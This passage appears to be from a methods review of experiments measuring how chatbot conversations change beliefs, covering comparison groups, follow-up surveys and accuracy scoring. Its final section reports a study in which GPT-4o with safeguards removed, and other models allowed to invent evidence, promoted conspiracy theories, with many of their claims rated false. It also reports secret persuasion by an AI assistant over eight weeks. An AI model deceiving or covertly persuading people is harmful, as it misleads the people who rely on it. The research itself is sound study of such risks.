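The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which some participants carry heavy boxes and the researchers want to show that this did not affect their mood. They decide to ignore any difference smaller than half a point. With 15 people in each group, the average moods differ by 0.32 points. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the plausible range runs from −0.99 to 0.35. The result is inconclusive because a difference of −0.99 would matter. With 200 people per group and the same averages,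 the range shrinks to between −0.498 and −0.142. The difference is now statistically significant, but the groups count as equivalent because the whole range is within the half point the researchers chose to ignore.

Luettgau and colleagues set their limits at −0.05 and 0.05. Their plausible range, −0.09 to 0.13, extends beyond both, so the result is inconclusive by their own standard. The chatbot may have been slightly worse than search, slightly better, or practically the same.

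The difference is unlikely to be large, though. In their model, a difference of 0.05 changes the odds of giving a higher rating by about 5 percent, and 0.13 changes them by about 14 percent. Limits of ±0.05 are strict, and the same data would have passed with limits of ±0.15. If the estimate stayed at 0.02, the researchers would have needed roughly 13 times as many participants to fit the range within their limits. The trial supports the conclusion that chatbots and search engines taught people roughly the same amount, but it doesn't establish that the amounts were equal.

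### Other comparisons with search

Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to answer questions about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. In both of their nationally representative samples, ChatGPT users learned more than people without help. ChatGPT and Google users did not differ substantively in learning or confidence, although working directly with ChatGPT improved people's comprehension of the material.

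Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and topics on which no answer is simply true. Their 194 participants, 70 percent of whom lived in sub-Saharan Africa, each researched one of four proposals or opinions, such as a ban on bottled water. Before and after, they listed arguments for and against and explained their own position. Chatbot users came up with an average of 2.77 new arguments, compared with 2.58 for searchers, and scored 2.82 for critical reasoning on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.85. Neither difference was significant, though the researchers had expected chatbot users to do worse. The sample was too small to reliably detect anything less than a moderate difference, so the study doesn't show that the two groups did equally well.

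In this study, chatbot users took longer than searchers, averaging 479 seconds on the task compared with 329. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that people may have found the chatbot more engaging or had to read long replies. So chatbots don't always produce the small time saving that Luettgau and colleagues found.

Tests like these may also miss differences in depth, because two groups can agree with the same true statements and still differ in how well they understand them. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen describe research by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. The AI-summary group then wrote shallower advice, which other people were less likely to adopt.

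Equal averages can also hide differences in where individuals end up. For instance, some searchers might find only pages about the new buses and others only pages about the night-shift workers, while the chatbot tells everyone about both. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen recorded how each person's opinion changed, which provides a partial check.

| Opinion after research | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
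| Unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Stronger | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Weaker | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Switched sides | 5.1% | 3.1% |

The two columns are similar, which is evidence against a large hidden difference of this kind. But the last row includes only five chatbot users and three searchers, and even matching percentages cannot show whether the same person would have switched sides with both tools.

*Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* describes how Google began in 2024 to move from pages of results to answers written by AI. A comparison group that uses Google today may therefore read AI-written answers too, in which case the experiment would compare two ways of getting information from AI. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen avoided some of this problem by building their own traditional search page. Chatbots have also changed since Luettgau and colleagues ran their trial with models from 2024, and OpenAI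 has since retired GPT-4o. Newer models might teach people more than search does, or influence their opinions more.

### Chatbots against fixed text

A fixed text can isolate what the conversation adds if it contains the same information as the chatbot. Ash, Galletta and Opocher came close to this in California before and after the November 2024 election. They built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide, and randomly assigned voters to use either it or an ordinary digital guide to answer questions about ballot measures. BallotBot users did better on in-depth questions and were less overconfident. Since the chatbot drew on the official guide, its advantage probably came from making the information easier to find or understand.

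*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared a chatbot, a static text and a set of links with a control group in three countries. The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by 0.097 standard deviations, a small but significant effect. The static text improved it by 0.042, which was not significant.

The relevant test of whether the conversation made the difference is the gap between the chatbot and the text, which is 0.055. If the groups were about equally large, that is only about 1.3 times the typical size of a chance difference, too little to distinguish from zero. All three forms of help also made people less willing to share false claims, by nearly the same amount, between 0.109 and 0.122 standard deviations.

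*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that takes no side can change what people consider important. Its 200 participants, all American adults, read three real dilemmas one after another and wrote advice on each. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers subtracted the importance participants gave to social concerns, such as tradition and caring for others, from the importance they gave to personal ones, such as achievement and independence.

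Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed the second with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which acted as a "thinking partner" that could not recommend a decision or promote any values. The remaining 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

After the second dilemma, the three chatbot groups had shifted toward personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers on a six-point scale. After the third, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08. The gap closed mostly because the chatbot groups' shift was temporary. They fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points between the second and third questionnaires. Roughly a third of the closing came from the readers, who rose by 0.11 points over the same period, though that rise may be noise.

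The text also differed from the conversations in that it added no new considerations, whereas a live chatbot could raise some. The conversations made the second task longer, with a median difference of 3.7 minutes. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot separate the effect of interacting with the chatbot from the effect of the extra time.

### Chatbots against thinking for oneself

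A person who spends ten minutes explaining their opinion may change it without any help. *Beyond argumentation* controls for this in the first of its two experiments, which together had 5,000 participants. A chatbot held a Socratic dialogue with people about gun restrictions related to mental illness, prompting them to spell out the arguments for their position. The comparison groups wrote a reflective paragraph, used an AI that helped them manage their emotions, or had an AI correct their grammar. Braley (2025) calls the reflective paragraph "solo guided reflection" in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, the public registration of a matching experiment.

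The Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than the other activities did, which suggests that the chatbot's questions added something that solitary writing did not. The transcripts suggest that people considered other perspectives rather than produced better arguments.

The second experiment covered abortion, handgun rules and voter identification, and compared the dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme views again became more moderate, and participants donated more across party lines. But someone having their grammar corrected has less reason to reconsider their position than someone writing a reflection, so some of the effect in this experiment could come from reflection that people could have done alone.

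*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 616 people in the UK, who placed their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The chatbot maintained that feminism had not gone far enough in one group, that it had gone too far in another, and had no assigned position in the third. The comparison group also spoke aloud, making a short recording of their own views.

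Compared with the people who made a recording, the "not far enough" group moved 0.96 points toward that position, and the "too far" group moved 0.38 points toward theirs. The gap between the two groups is 1.34 points. Without a comparison group, the bound for opposed chatbots would show only that the mean of the two groups' distances from their unaided average was at least 0.67 points. The comparison group shows that the "not far enough" chatbot moved people more than twice as far as the "too far" chatbot.

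The third group moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough", although its chatbot had no instruction to take a side. Frantzi and colleagues think this reflects a tendency in the model, and that widely accepted arguments for the opposite view may also be scarcer. The choice of comparison group allows another explanation, because the chatbot introduced new facts or examples in 73 percent of these conversations, while the people making a recording heard only themselves. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who researched political topics with a search engine became more progressive by about as much as chatbot users did. If the same is true of feminism, a comparison group that searched for ten minutes might have moved in the same direction, and the chatbot's persuasion effect would have been smaller than 0.37 points, or even zero.

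## What can follow-up surveys reveal?

A comparison group shows how people's beliefs would change without the AI, but only for as long as researchers keep surveying it. An experiment that ends on the day of the conversation covers only the first few minutes of that change. If the effect later shrinks, follow-up surveys of both groups show how much of the decline comes from the AI group returning toward its earlier beliefs and how much comes from the comparison group moving toward the AI group's beliefs.

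### Why a lasting change need not be learning

A lasting change of mind may be evidence of learning, but it isn't proof. Psychologists have found that people who weigh the arguments tend to keep a new view longer than people who respond to emotional appeals or to who is speaking. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that participants' belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months. They take this as a sign that participants had seriously considered the chatbot's arguments.

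A lasting effect makes some explanations less likely. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small effect after five to ten months, and argue that careless answers or attempts to please the researchers would be unlikely to produce it. But how long a belief lasts doesn't show whether it is true. If a chatbot falsely tells Dana that the driving charge will pay for free school meals, and she believes it for ten years, she has had a lasting change of belief without learning anything.

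Follow-up surveys can also show whether the gap between the groups lasts, which is different from whether the belief lasts. Under pure accelerated learning, the chatbot only brings people sooner to a view they were going to reach anyway, so the gap closes as the other group catches up. The longer the gap lasts, the harder it is to argue that acceleration explains the whole effect.

### Fading and catching up

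Let A1 be the AI group's average just after the conversation and AT its average at a later survey. Let S1 and ST be the comparison group's averages at the same two times. The gap starts at A1 − S1 and ends at AT − ST, so the amount by which it closes is

(A1 − S1) − (AT − ST) = (A1 − AT) + (ST − S1)

The first term on the right, A1 − AT, is how far the AI group has drifted back, or *fading*. The second, ST − S1, is how far the comparison group has moved toward the AI group's first position, or *catching up*.

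Suppose the AI group in Dana's city averages 50 after the conversation and 47 six months later, while the comparison group rises from 40 to 44. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 3, so persistence is 30 percent. Of the 7 points lost, 3 faded and the comparison group caught up on the other 4. Persistence would also be 30 percent if the AI group had dropped to 43 and the comparison group had stayed at 40, but then all 7 points would have faded.

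If support for the charge rises steadily without AI, and the AI only accelerates that rise, the gap between the groups should close without any fall in the AI group's support. The 3 points that faded must therefore have been a temporary shift, even though the comparison group's rise looks like acceleration.

News complicates the calculation. Suppose the city announces a discount for residents in the fourth month, and support rises by 5 points in both groups.

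| | AI group | Comparison group | Fading | Catching up | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the news | 50 → 47 | 40 → 44 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| With the news | 50 → 52 | 40 → 49 | −2 | 9 | 3 |

The announcement moves both groups equally, so it closes none of the gap. But it lowers the figure for fading by 5 points and raises the figure for catching up by 5. The two terms describe how the averages changed, and researchers need other evidence to find out why.

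*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a study of about 50 people in which a chatbot tried to change participants' moral judgments. The researchers used an index to measure how far those judgments moved in the intended direction. The index nearly doubled, from 0.087 just after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. It also rose in the control condition, where the chatbot was neutral, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between the two conditions grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. This comparison is rough because the researchers calculated the index somewhat differently in the control condition.

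A gap may also remain because the control group has not had enough time to catch up. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, a conversation with an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The gap between them and the control group was practically the same after 14 days. That counts against a shift lasting only a few days, but the control group may need more than two weeks to catch up.

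In Dana's city, if the comparison group kept gaining 4 points every six months and the AI group stayed at 47, the remaining 3-point gap would close after another four and a half months. If the comparison group had already stopped at 44, the gap would never close. Researchers need at least a third survey to tell these cases apart.

Follow-up surveys also need a large sample. Suppose people's ratings change between the two surveys with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each group has 300 people. The estimates of fading and catching up would then each have a margin of error of about 2.3 points. If researchers estimated 3 points of fading and 4 points of catching up, they could tell that both had happened, but not which was larger.

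### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

The 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories worked much like those in *Just the Facts*. They involved 2,190 Americans who believed at least one conspiracy theory. In the treatment group, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued against each person's chosen theory for 8.4 minutes on average, while the comparison group talked with the same model about something unrelated.

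In the first experiment, belief in the chosen theory fell by 16.8 points more in the AI group than in the comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief fell by about 21 percent in the AI group and 1 percent in the comparison group. The researchers surveyed these participants again after ten days and after two months.

Costello and colleagues estimate that the AI group's average changed by 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, with a plausible range from −2.2 to 2.3. They also describe the effect, meaning the gap between the AI and comparison groups, as "virtually undiminished" after two months. If neither the AI group's average nor the gap changed much, the comparison group's average cannot have changed much either.

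The researchers also asked about 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were staged. Average belief in the theories that participants had believed at the start fell by 9.4 points in the AI group and 3.3 in the comparison group, a gap of 6.1 points. Here too, the comparison group had not caught up after two months. The gap was then 5.3 points, though the plausible range ran from 2.3 to 8.4.

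For these two months, the results look like redirected belief. The comparison group could still have caught up later, but that is unlikely because the largest cluster of theories concerned the assassination of John F. Kennedy in 1963, and believers had already had years or decades to come across the evidence against these theories. Costello and colleagues also cite a 2024 article by Williams and colleagues titled *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories—but not often*.

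If someone would otherwise have believed in a second gunman for the rest of their life, a chatbot can't have sped up a change of mind, so any lasting drop in their belief is redirection. The drop can still reflect learning, since a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true.

The average drop combines very different reactions. Right after the conversation, 27 percent of the AI group rated their theory below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the comparison group. A few of that 27 percent might have given up the theory within a few years anyway, and the chatbot would only have made them do so sooner.

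### A follow-up in disguise

People who know that a survey is a follow-up may try to give the same answers as before. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, hid the connection between the surveys from participants. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated their view of US support for Ukraine on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The experiment excluded anyone who chose 4 (keep support at its current level). The others could talk with GPT-4o for six minutes.

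In one group, the chatbot tried to move people toward 4, the middle of the scale, whichever side they started on. In that group, 33 percent moved closer to the middle, compared with 9 percent of the comparison group. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Walter estimates that the chatbot moved people an average of 0.39 scale points closer to the middle, relative to the comparison group.

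About a month later, 70 percent of the participants answered the Ukraine question again in what looked like an unrelated survey. It came from a different researcher account, with a new layout and color scheme and extra questions on other subjects. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant. Since the participants had little reason to connect the two surveys, they were probably not just trying to be consistent or to please the researcher.

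But the comparison group is a poor guide to how people's views would have developed without AI. Walter wanted both groups to spend the same time thinking about Ukraine, so the comparison group also discussed the war with a chatbot. Walter calls this chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to confirm people's existing views, give them supporting facts, leave them more confident, and avoid any argument that might make them reconsider.

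The comparison group's chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed people toward the extremes that day. In that group, 84 percent kept the same position, and slightly more people moved toward the middle than away from it. But some of the group might have become more moderate over the next month if the chatbot hadn't given them new reasons to keep their positions. The gap between the groups a month later could therefore reflect both one chatbot moving people and the other keeping people from moving. Walter also reports only the difference between the groups at the follow-up, so it is unclear how much either group moved in the meantime.

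In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot that claimed to belong to one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. People whose chatbot claimed to be from the other party but agreed with them, for example, felt warmer toward that party afterwards than people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. Most of the study's effects had disappeared by the follow-up, which the researchers also presented as an unrelated study.

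At least four weeks later, 82 percent of participants answered again, and nearly all the differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from zero. The exception was that people who had heard a chatbot from their own party disagree with them still saw a wider distance between their own position and their party's. This difference between groups was 3.9 points, compared with 5.4 on the day they heard the chatbot.

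All four groups in this experiment had a political conversation, so even a full set of averages would not show how people's views would have developed without the conversation.

### Beliefs about events that are still unfolding

Researchers are more likely to find accelerated learning by studying a conspiracy theory about something that happened last week than a long-standing one. Investigators are still publishing facts about the recent event, and some people who believe the theory now may give it up within a month. Believers in long-standing theories have mostly stopped changing their minds.

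Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied two such cases in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. The first experiment, run 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the event. The second, run 6 to 8 days after the assassination of activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, included 1,042. About half the participants talked with a chatbot that argued against their theory, a quarter read a list of 15 facts known at the time, and a quarter debated cats and dogs with a chatbot.

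The chatbot reduced belief even though it had little evidence to work with. It lowered participants' belief in their own theories by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points in the Kirk experiment compared with the debate about pets, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list of facts. The list therefore lowered belief by only about 1.4 and 1.0 points, respectively, compared with the debate about pets.

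Reading 15 published facts did little to change these people's minds, which is surprising if such facts would soon have changed them anyway. This counts against the idea that the chatbot was mainly telling people what they would soon have learned from the news. But the list contained only what was known in the first days, and facts that came out later might have been more convincing. People can also skim a list more easily than they can avoid a month of news coverage.

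Following the same beliefs over the next few months would have directly tested whether the chatbot had accelerated learning. If it had, belief in the comparison groups should have fallen to the AI group's level as more facts came out. But Costello and colleagues asked about other events in their follow-ups, because they wanted to know whether the conversation had made people less prone to conspiracy theories in general.

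Two months after the first shooting, police charged a man found hiding on Trump's property with a second assassination attempt. People who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about this attempt. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked 872 returning participants about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. They detected no difference between the groups. The estimate was half a point, with a plausible range of about 3 points in either direction.

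Costello and colleagues also report that the change in a person's beliefs about Kirk's death predicted a change 12 percent as large in their beliefs about the church shooting. Like Lin and colleagues' figure of slightly more than a third, this is a prediction from each person's first change of belief, not a share of the gap between groups. Costello and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because something other than the experiment could have affected both sets of beliefs.

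The motives of the man who shot at Trump were still unclear two years later, so the comparison group may have had little new information to catch up on. More was known about Kirk's killer from the start. A study that tracked beliefs about both events could have compared how fast the comparison groups changed their minds as information came out.

### What can distort a later survey

Dropout can make an effect look more lasting than it is. Suppose the AI group in Dana's city averages 50 after the conversation, and the least convinced fifth, who average 30, ignore the next survey. The rest average 55, so the group appears to have gained 5 points although nobody has changed their mind. A real drop of 5 points among those who remain could therefore go unnoticed.

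Researchers sometimes handle dropouts by assuming that everyone who left went back to their first answer. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues made this assumption for 26 people who quit after starting the chat, and the estimated effect fell only from 13.1 points to 12.5. The assumption matters more when many people leave. In the two-month follow-up of the 2024 study, 32 percent of the AI group and 31 percent of the comparison group were missing. If all the missing people had returned to their original belief and the rest had kept the full 16.8-point effect, the average effect would have been about 11 points.

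Costello and colleagues report a similar calculation that gives 12.7 points. But it counts 14 percent of participants as missing, which is closer to the dropout after ten days (about 16 percent) than after two months. Either way, a large effect would remain.

A second check compares people who return with those who don't. Walter found that the chatbot had initially moved the people who later returned by almost exactly the same amount as it moved participants overall, so it's unlikely that only the most persuaded came back. This check can't show what happened to the missing people's views over the following month.

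In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, 86 percent of the people who had talked with the debunking chatbot returned, compared with 82 percent of the others. The chatbot group scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. When Costello and colleagues gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who had left, this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

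What people read and hear after the conversation can also distort the follow-up results. Members of the comparison group can open a chatbot on their own and ask about the driving charge. If it changes their minds, the gap closes and the researchers record this as catching up, even though a chatbot helped. As more people use chatbots, a comparison group is less likely to go six months without discussing the topic with one. Researchers can at least use the later survey to ask participants whether they have done so.

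A conversation may also change what people see afterwards. In the second of the 2024 experiments, people who had talked with the debunking chatbot were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. If they did, they would have seen fewer posts defending it. This would be a consequence of the conversation and would count toward redirected belief, but the later survey would measure the combined effect of eight minutes with a chatbot and months of seeing different posts.

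People may repeat answers they remember giving, which can hide both fading and catching up. If Dana remembers that she answered 50 last time, she may say 50 again even though her support has weakened. A neighbor in the comparison group may repeat 40 even though the local paper has partly convinced him. Each answer helps keep the gap at its original size. A longer wait or a disguised survey like Walter's makes this less likely. Researchers can also skip the first survey after the conversation for a random part of each group, so that those people have no answer from after the conversation to repeat.

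### Giving the comparison group the conversation later

In a *delayed-treatment design*, the comparison group has the conversation after a wait. Medical researchers call this a waiting-list control, and often use it so that every patient eventually gets the treatment. In studies of belief, the effect of the later conversation also helps to show why the comparison group's beliefs changed during the wait.

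In Dana's city, the comparison group rose from 40 to 44 in six months. Suppose researchers now randomly choose half of its members to have the conversation that the AI group had at the start. If they had reached 44 by picking up some of the facts the chatbot uses, less of the conversation would be new to them. It might then bring them to 50, a gain of 6 points instead of the original 10, which would suggest that the comparison group had caught up by 4 points through learning some of the same things.

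But the comparison group may have risen to 44 only because the city announced a discount that made the charge more attractive to everyone. The chatbot's facts would then still be new to that group, and the conversation might add the full 10 points, bringing its average to 54. The discount would also have raised the AI group's average by 4 points, so without it the AI group would have been at 43 instead of 47. That would mean 7 of the original 10 points had faded and the comparison group had not caught up at all.

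The original two surveys give the same four averages in both cases, but the delayed conversation can help distinguish them. A smaller effect isn't conclusive, because people may have grown more attached to their opinions during the wait, or the arguments may have become dated. The delayed conversation also has to use the same chatbot, which is difficult if its developer retires the model in the meantime.

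The half of the comparison group that never talks with the chatbot is also important, because it shows how beliefs change without the chatbot. If everyone in the group had the conversation, the researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining 3-point gap would have closed without it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) comes close to this design. For eight weeks, an AI assistant secretly argued for or against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in its conversations with one group. A second group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about it during the final survey. This group answered the main questions before that conversation, so it could serve as a comparison group for the eight weeks and then as an AI group for the single conversation. But no group had that conversation at the start, so the experiment cannot show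 whether eight weeks of ordinary life changed the conversation's effect.

The same approach could extend the research on unfolding conspiracy theories. Both shootings happened after the chatbots' training data ended, so the researchers wrote the known facts into the instructions. A year later, they could have a chatbot with the same instructions talk with people who still hadn't had the conversation. If these people's belief had already fallen during the year, and the chatbot lowered it by much less than 7 points, they had probably learned on their own much of what the chatbot could have told them in the first week.

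## Does movement toward the truth show that people learned?

Follow-up surveys show how long a new belief lasts, but a false belief can last as long as a true one. On many questions, researchers know the right answer and can check whether a conversation moved people toward it. A persuasion effect doesn't show this, because it can be the same whether people moved toward the truth or away from it.

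A person can move toward the truth whether a chatbot accelerated their learning or redirected their belief, so accuracy doesn't settle which happened. It does help show whether people learned anything at all. The best evidence comes from experiments in which chatbots argued both for and against conspiracy theories, and often moved people about as far in either direction.

### Two ways to score accuracy

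*Truth discernment* is how much more a person believes true statements than false ones. To measure it, researchers ask people to rate a mixed list of statements, then subtract the average rating of the false ones from the average rating of the true ones.

Suppose the researchers in Dana's city write five true and five false statements about the driving charge, and Dana rates each from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Her ratings average 60 for the true statements and 40 for the false ones, so her discernment is 20. If she then rates every statement one point higher, the averages become 61 and 41, and her discernment is still 20. She has become a little more trusting but no better at telling true from false. If the conversation instead raises her average for the true statements to 70 and lowers her average for the false ones to 35, her discernment rises to 35.

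If a study asks only about false statements, suspicion can look like learning. Suppose Dana comes away doubting everything and lowers all ten ratings by 10 points. Researchers who had asked only about the false statements would report that the chatbot had corrected her. This can happen in practice. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested AI fact-checking with 2,159 Americans and found that the AI's verdicts could make people trust accurate headlines less, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*.

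The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who is certain and right scores 0, someone certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose a chatbot argues for two claims, one true and one false, and raises Dana's belief in each by 15 points.

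| Claim | Belief before | Belief after | Change in belief | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| False | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 0.09 | 0.2025 |

A persuasion measure counts both changes as 15 points. Dana's Brier score improves for the true claim but worsens by more for the false one, so her average worsens from 0.09 to 0.1125, even though her discernment stays at 40 points.

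One measure can improve while the other worsens. If the chatbot had raised her belief in the true claim to 100 percent, her discernment would have improved from 40 to 55, but her average Brier score would still have worsened, from 0.09 to about 0.101. Discernment measures how well people separate true claims from false ones, while the Brier score also depends on whether they are as confident as they should be.

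Confidence matters because chatbots can make people surer without making them more accurate. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong, and always let them decline to answer. People with the AI almost never declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but were nearly twice as confident. Payments for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made them decline more often, though still far less than people without AI.

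On a yes-or-no question, declining to answer is much like saying 50 percent, which scores 0.25. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.81. Because Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that the AI got wrong, their experiments show how people respond to bad advice but don't measure how often people would get it.

### A test that needs no answer key

Both scores require researchers to know which claims are true. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test that doesn't require this. The test compares how much a person's belief moves with how much more certain the person becomes.

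*Movement* is the square of the change in a person's stated probability p. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when someone says 50 percent and 0 when they are certain either way. For a rational learner, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Uncertainty in this sense is also the Brier score that a well-calibrated person can expect. If 70 percent of the claims that Dana rates at 70 percent are true, her average score on them is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which equals 0.7 × 0.3. When she learns something, she can expect her score to improve by as much as her uncertainty drops.

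The rule holds because rational people can't predict which way their own beliefs will move. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 30 percent chance the charge will cut traffic by a tenth. If she knew that tomorrow's newspaper would raise her estimate to 50 percent, it should already be 50 percent today. So if the newspaper might raise her estimate, it must also be able to lower it.

Suppose the paper is about to report a traffic study that will move her belief to either 50 or 10 percent, with equal chances. Her belief will change by 0.2 in both cases, so movement, the square of that change, is 0.04. Her uncertainty is now 0.21 and will become either 0.25 or 0.09, an average of 0.17. The average drop in uncertainty is therefore 0.04, the same as the movement.

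Suppose a chatbot takes everyone in an experiment from 30 to 50 percent. Movement is again 0.04, but uncertainty has risen by 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.25. This doesn't establish a violation of the rule, because the rule applies to the average over all the ways the evidence could have turned out, and the experiment includes only one of them. Everyone has received the same evidence, so they may all be in Dana's position on a day when the study turned out well for the charge. Recruiting another thousand people would not help, because they would hear the same evidence.

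Researchers therefore need many questions. If chatbots move people from 30 to 50 percent on half of a hundred questions and from 30 to 10 percent on the other half, average belief stays at 30 percent. If people go from 30 to 50 percent on nearly all of them, either the chatbots move people too easily or the starting belief of 30 percent was too low. The choice of questions also matters. Most conspiracy theories are false, so good evidence should lower belief in nearly all of them, and sensible people who start out believing them could fail a test that covers only conspiracy theories.

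The test also has a blind spot when researchers ask only once before and once after the conversation. The difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty then simplifies to

(1 − 2p) × (average change in belief)

where p is the starting belief. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. For people who start at 50 percent it is zero, no matter what the chatbot does to their beliefs.

Repeated surveys make the test more useful. Someone who goes from 30 to 50 percent after a conversation and is back at 30 a month later has a total movement of 0.08, but is no surer than at the start. This might be reasonable on a single question, because new evidence could have canceled out the old. If it happened on many questions, it would suggest that the chatbots were changing people's beliefs without teaching them much.

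The test works only for beliefs that people can state as probabilities. Most of the political experiments asked how much participants agreed with a policy, and an answer like Dana's 40 for the driving charge is a level of support, not a probability.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

If people move toward the truth because they recognize good arguments, chatbots should persuade them of true claims more easily than of false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026).

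As in the earlier conspiracy experiments, participants described a theory and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, but this time only people who were unsure, with a rating between 25 and 75, could continue. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An AI fact-checker classified 91 percent of the theories as false and only 2 percent as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

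The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers instructed the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, which were among the most advanced models at the time. The instructions allowed the chatbots to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

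The table shows how much participants' belief in their theory changed and, when the chatbot argued for the theory, what share of its supporting claims the AI fact-checker rated false.

| Chatbot | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
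| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the chatbots were free to lie, arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. In the first two experiments, the changes in belief in the two directions were too similar to tell apart. In the fourth, Gemini was more persuasive when it argued against the theories, while Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive when they argued for them.

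GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of cases and refused in another 15.6 percent. People assigned to this chatbot, which was meant to mislead them, ended up believing their theory 14.0 points less.

These figures are before-and-after changes because the experiments had no comparison group. Costello and colleagues left one out because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who talked about something else. The lack of a comparison group doesn't affect the distance between the two groups, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment. By the bound for opposed chatbots, people therefore ended up an average of at least 12.9 points from what they would have believed that day without the conversation.

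But the claim that the two effects were equally large depends on how a comparison group's ratings would have changed. If ratings would have dropped by 1 point anyway, the chatbot that argued for the theories raised belief by 14.6 points, and the one that argued against them lowered it by 11.1. The difference between the two effects would then be 3.5 points, not 1.5. If ratings would have risen by 1 point instead, the effect toward the truth would be slightly larger than the effect away from it.

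Even when AI is equally persuasive for and against a false theory, the loss in accuracy can be larger than the gain. Participants in the first experiment started at an average of 55. For a person at that average, the Brier score on a false theory is 0.30. The score improves by 0.12, to 0.18, after a typical conversation against the theory and worsens by 0.17, to 0.47, after a typical conversation for it.

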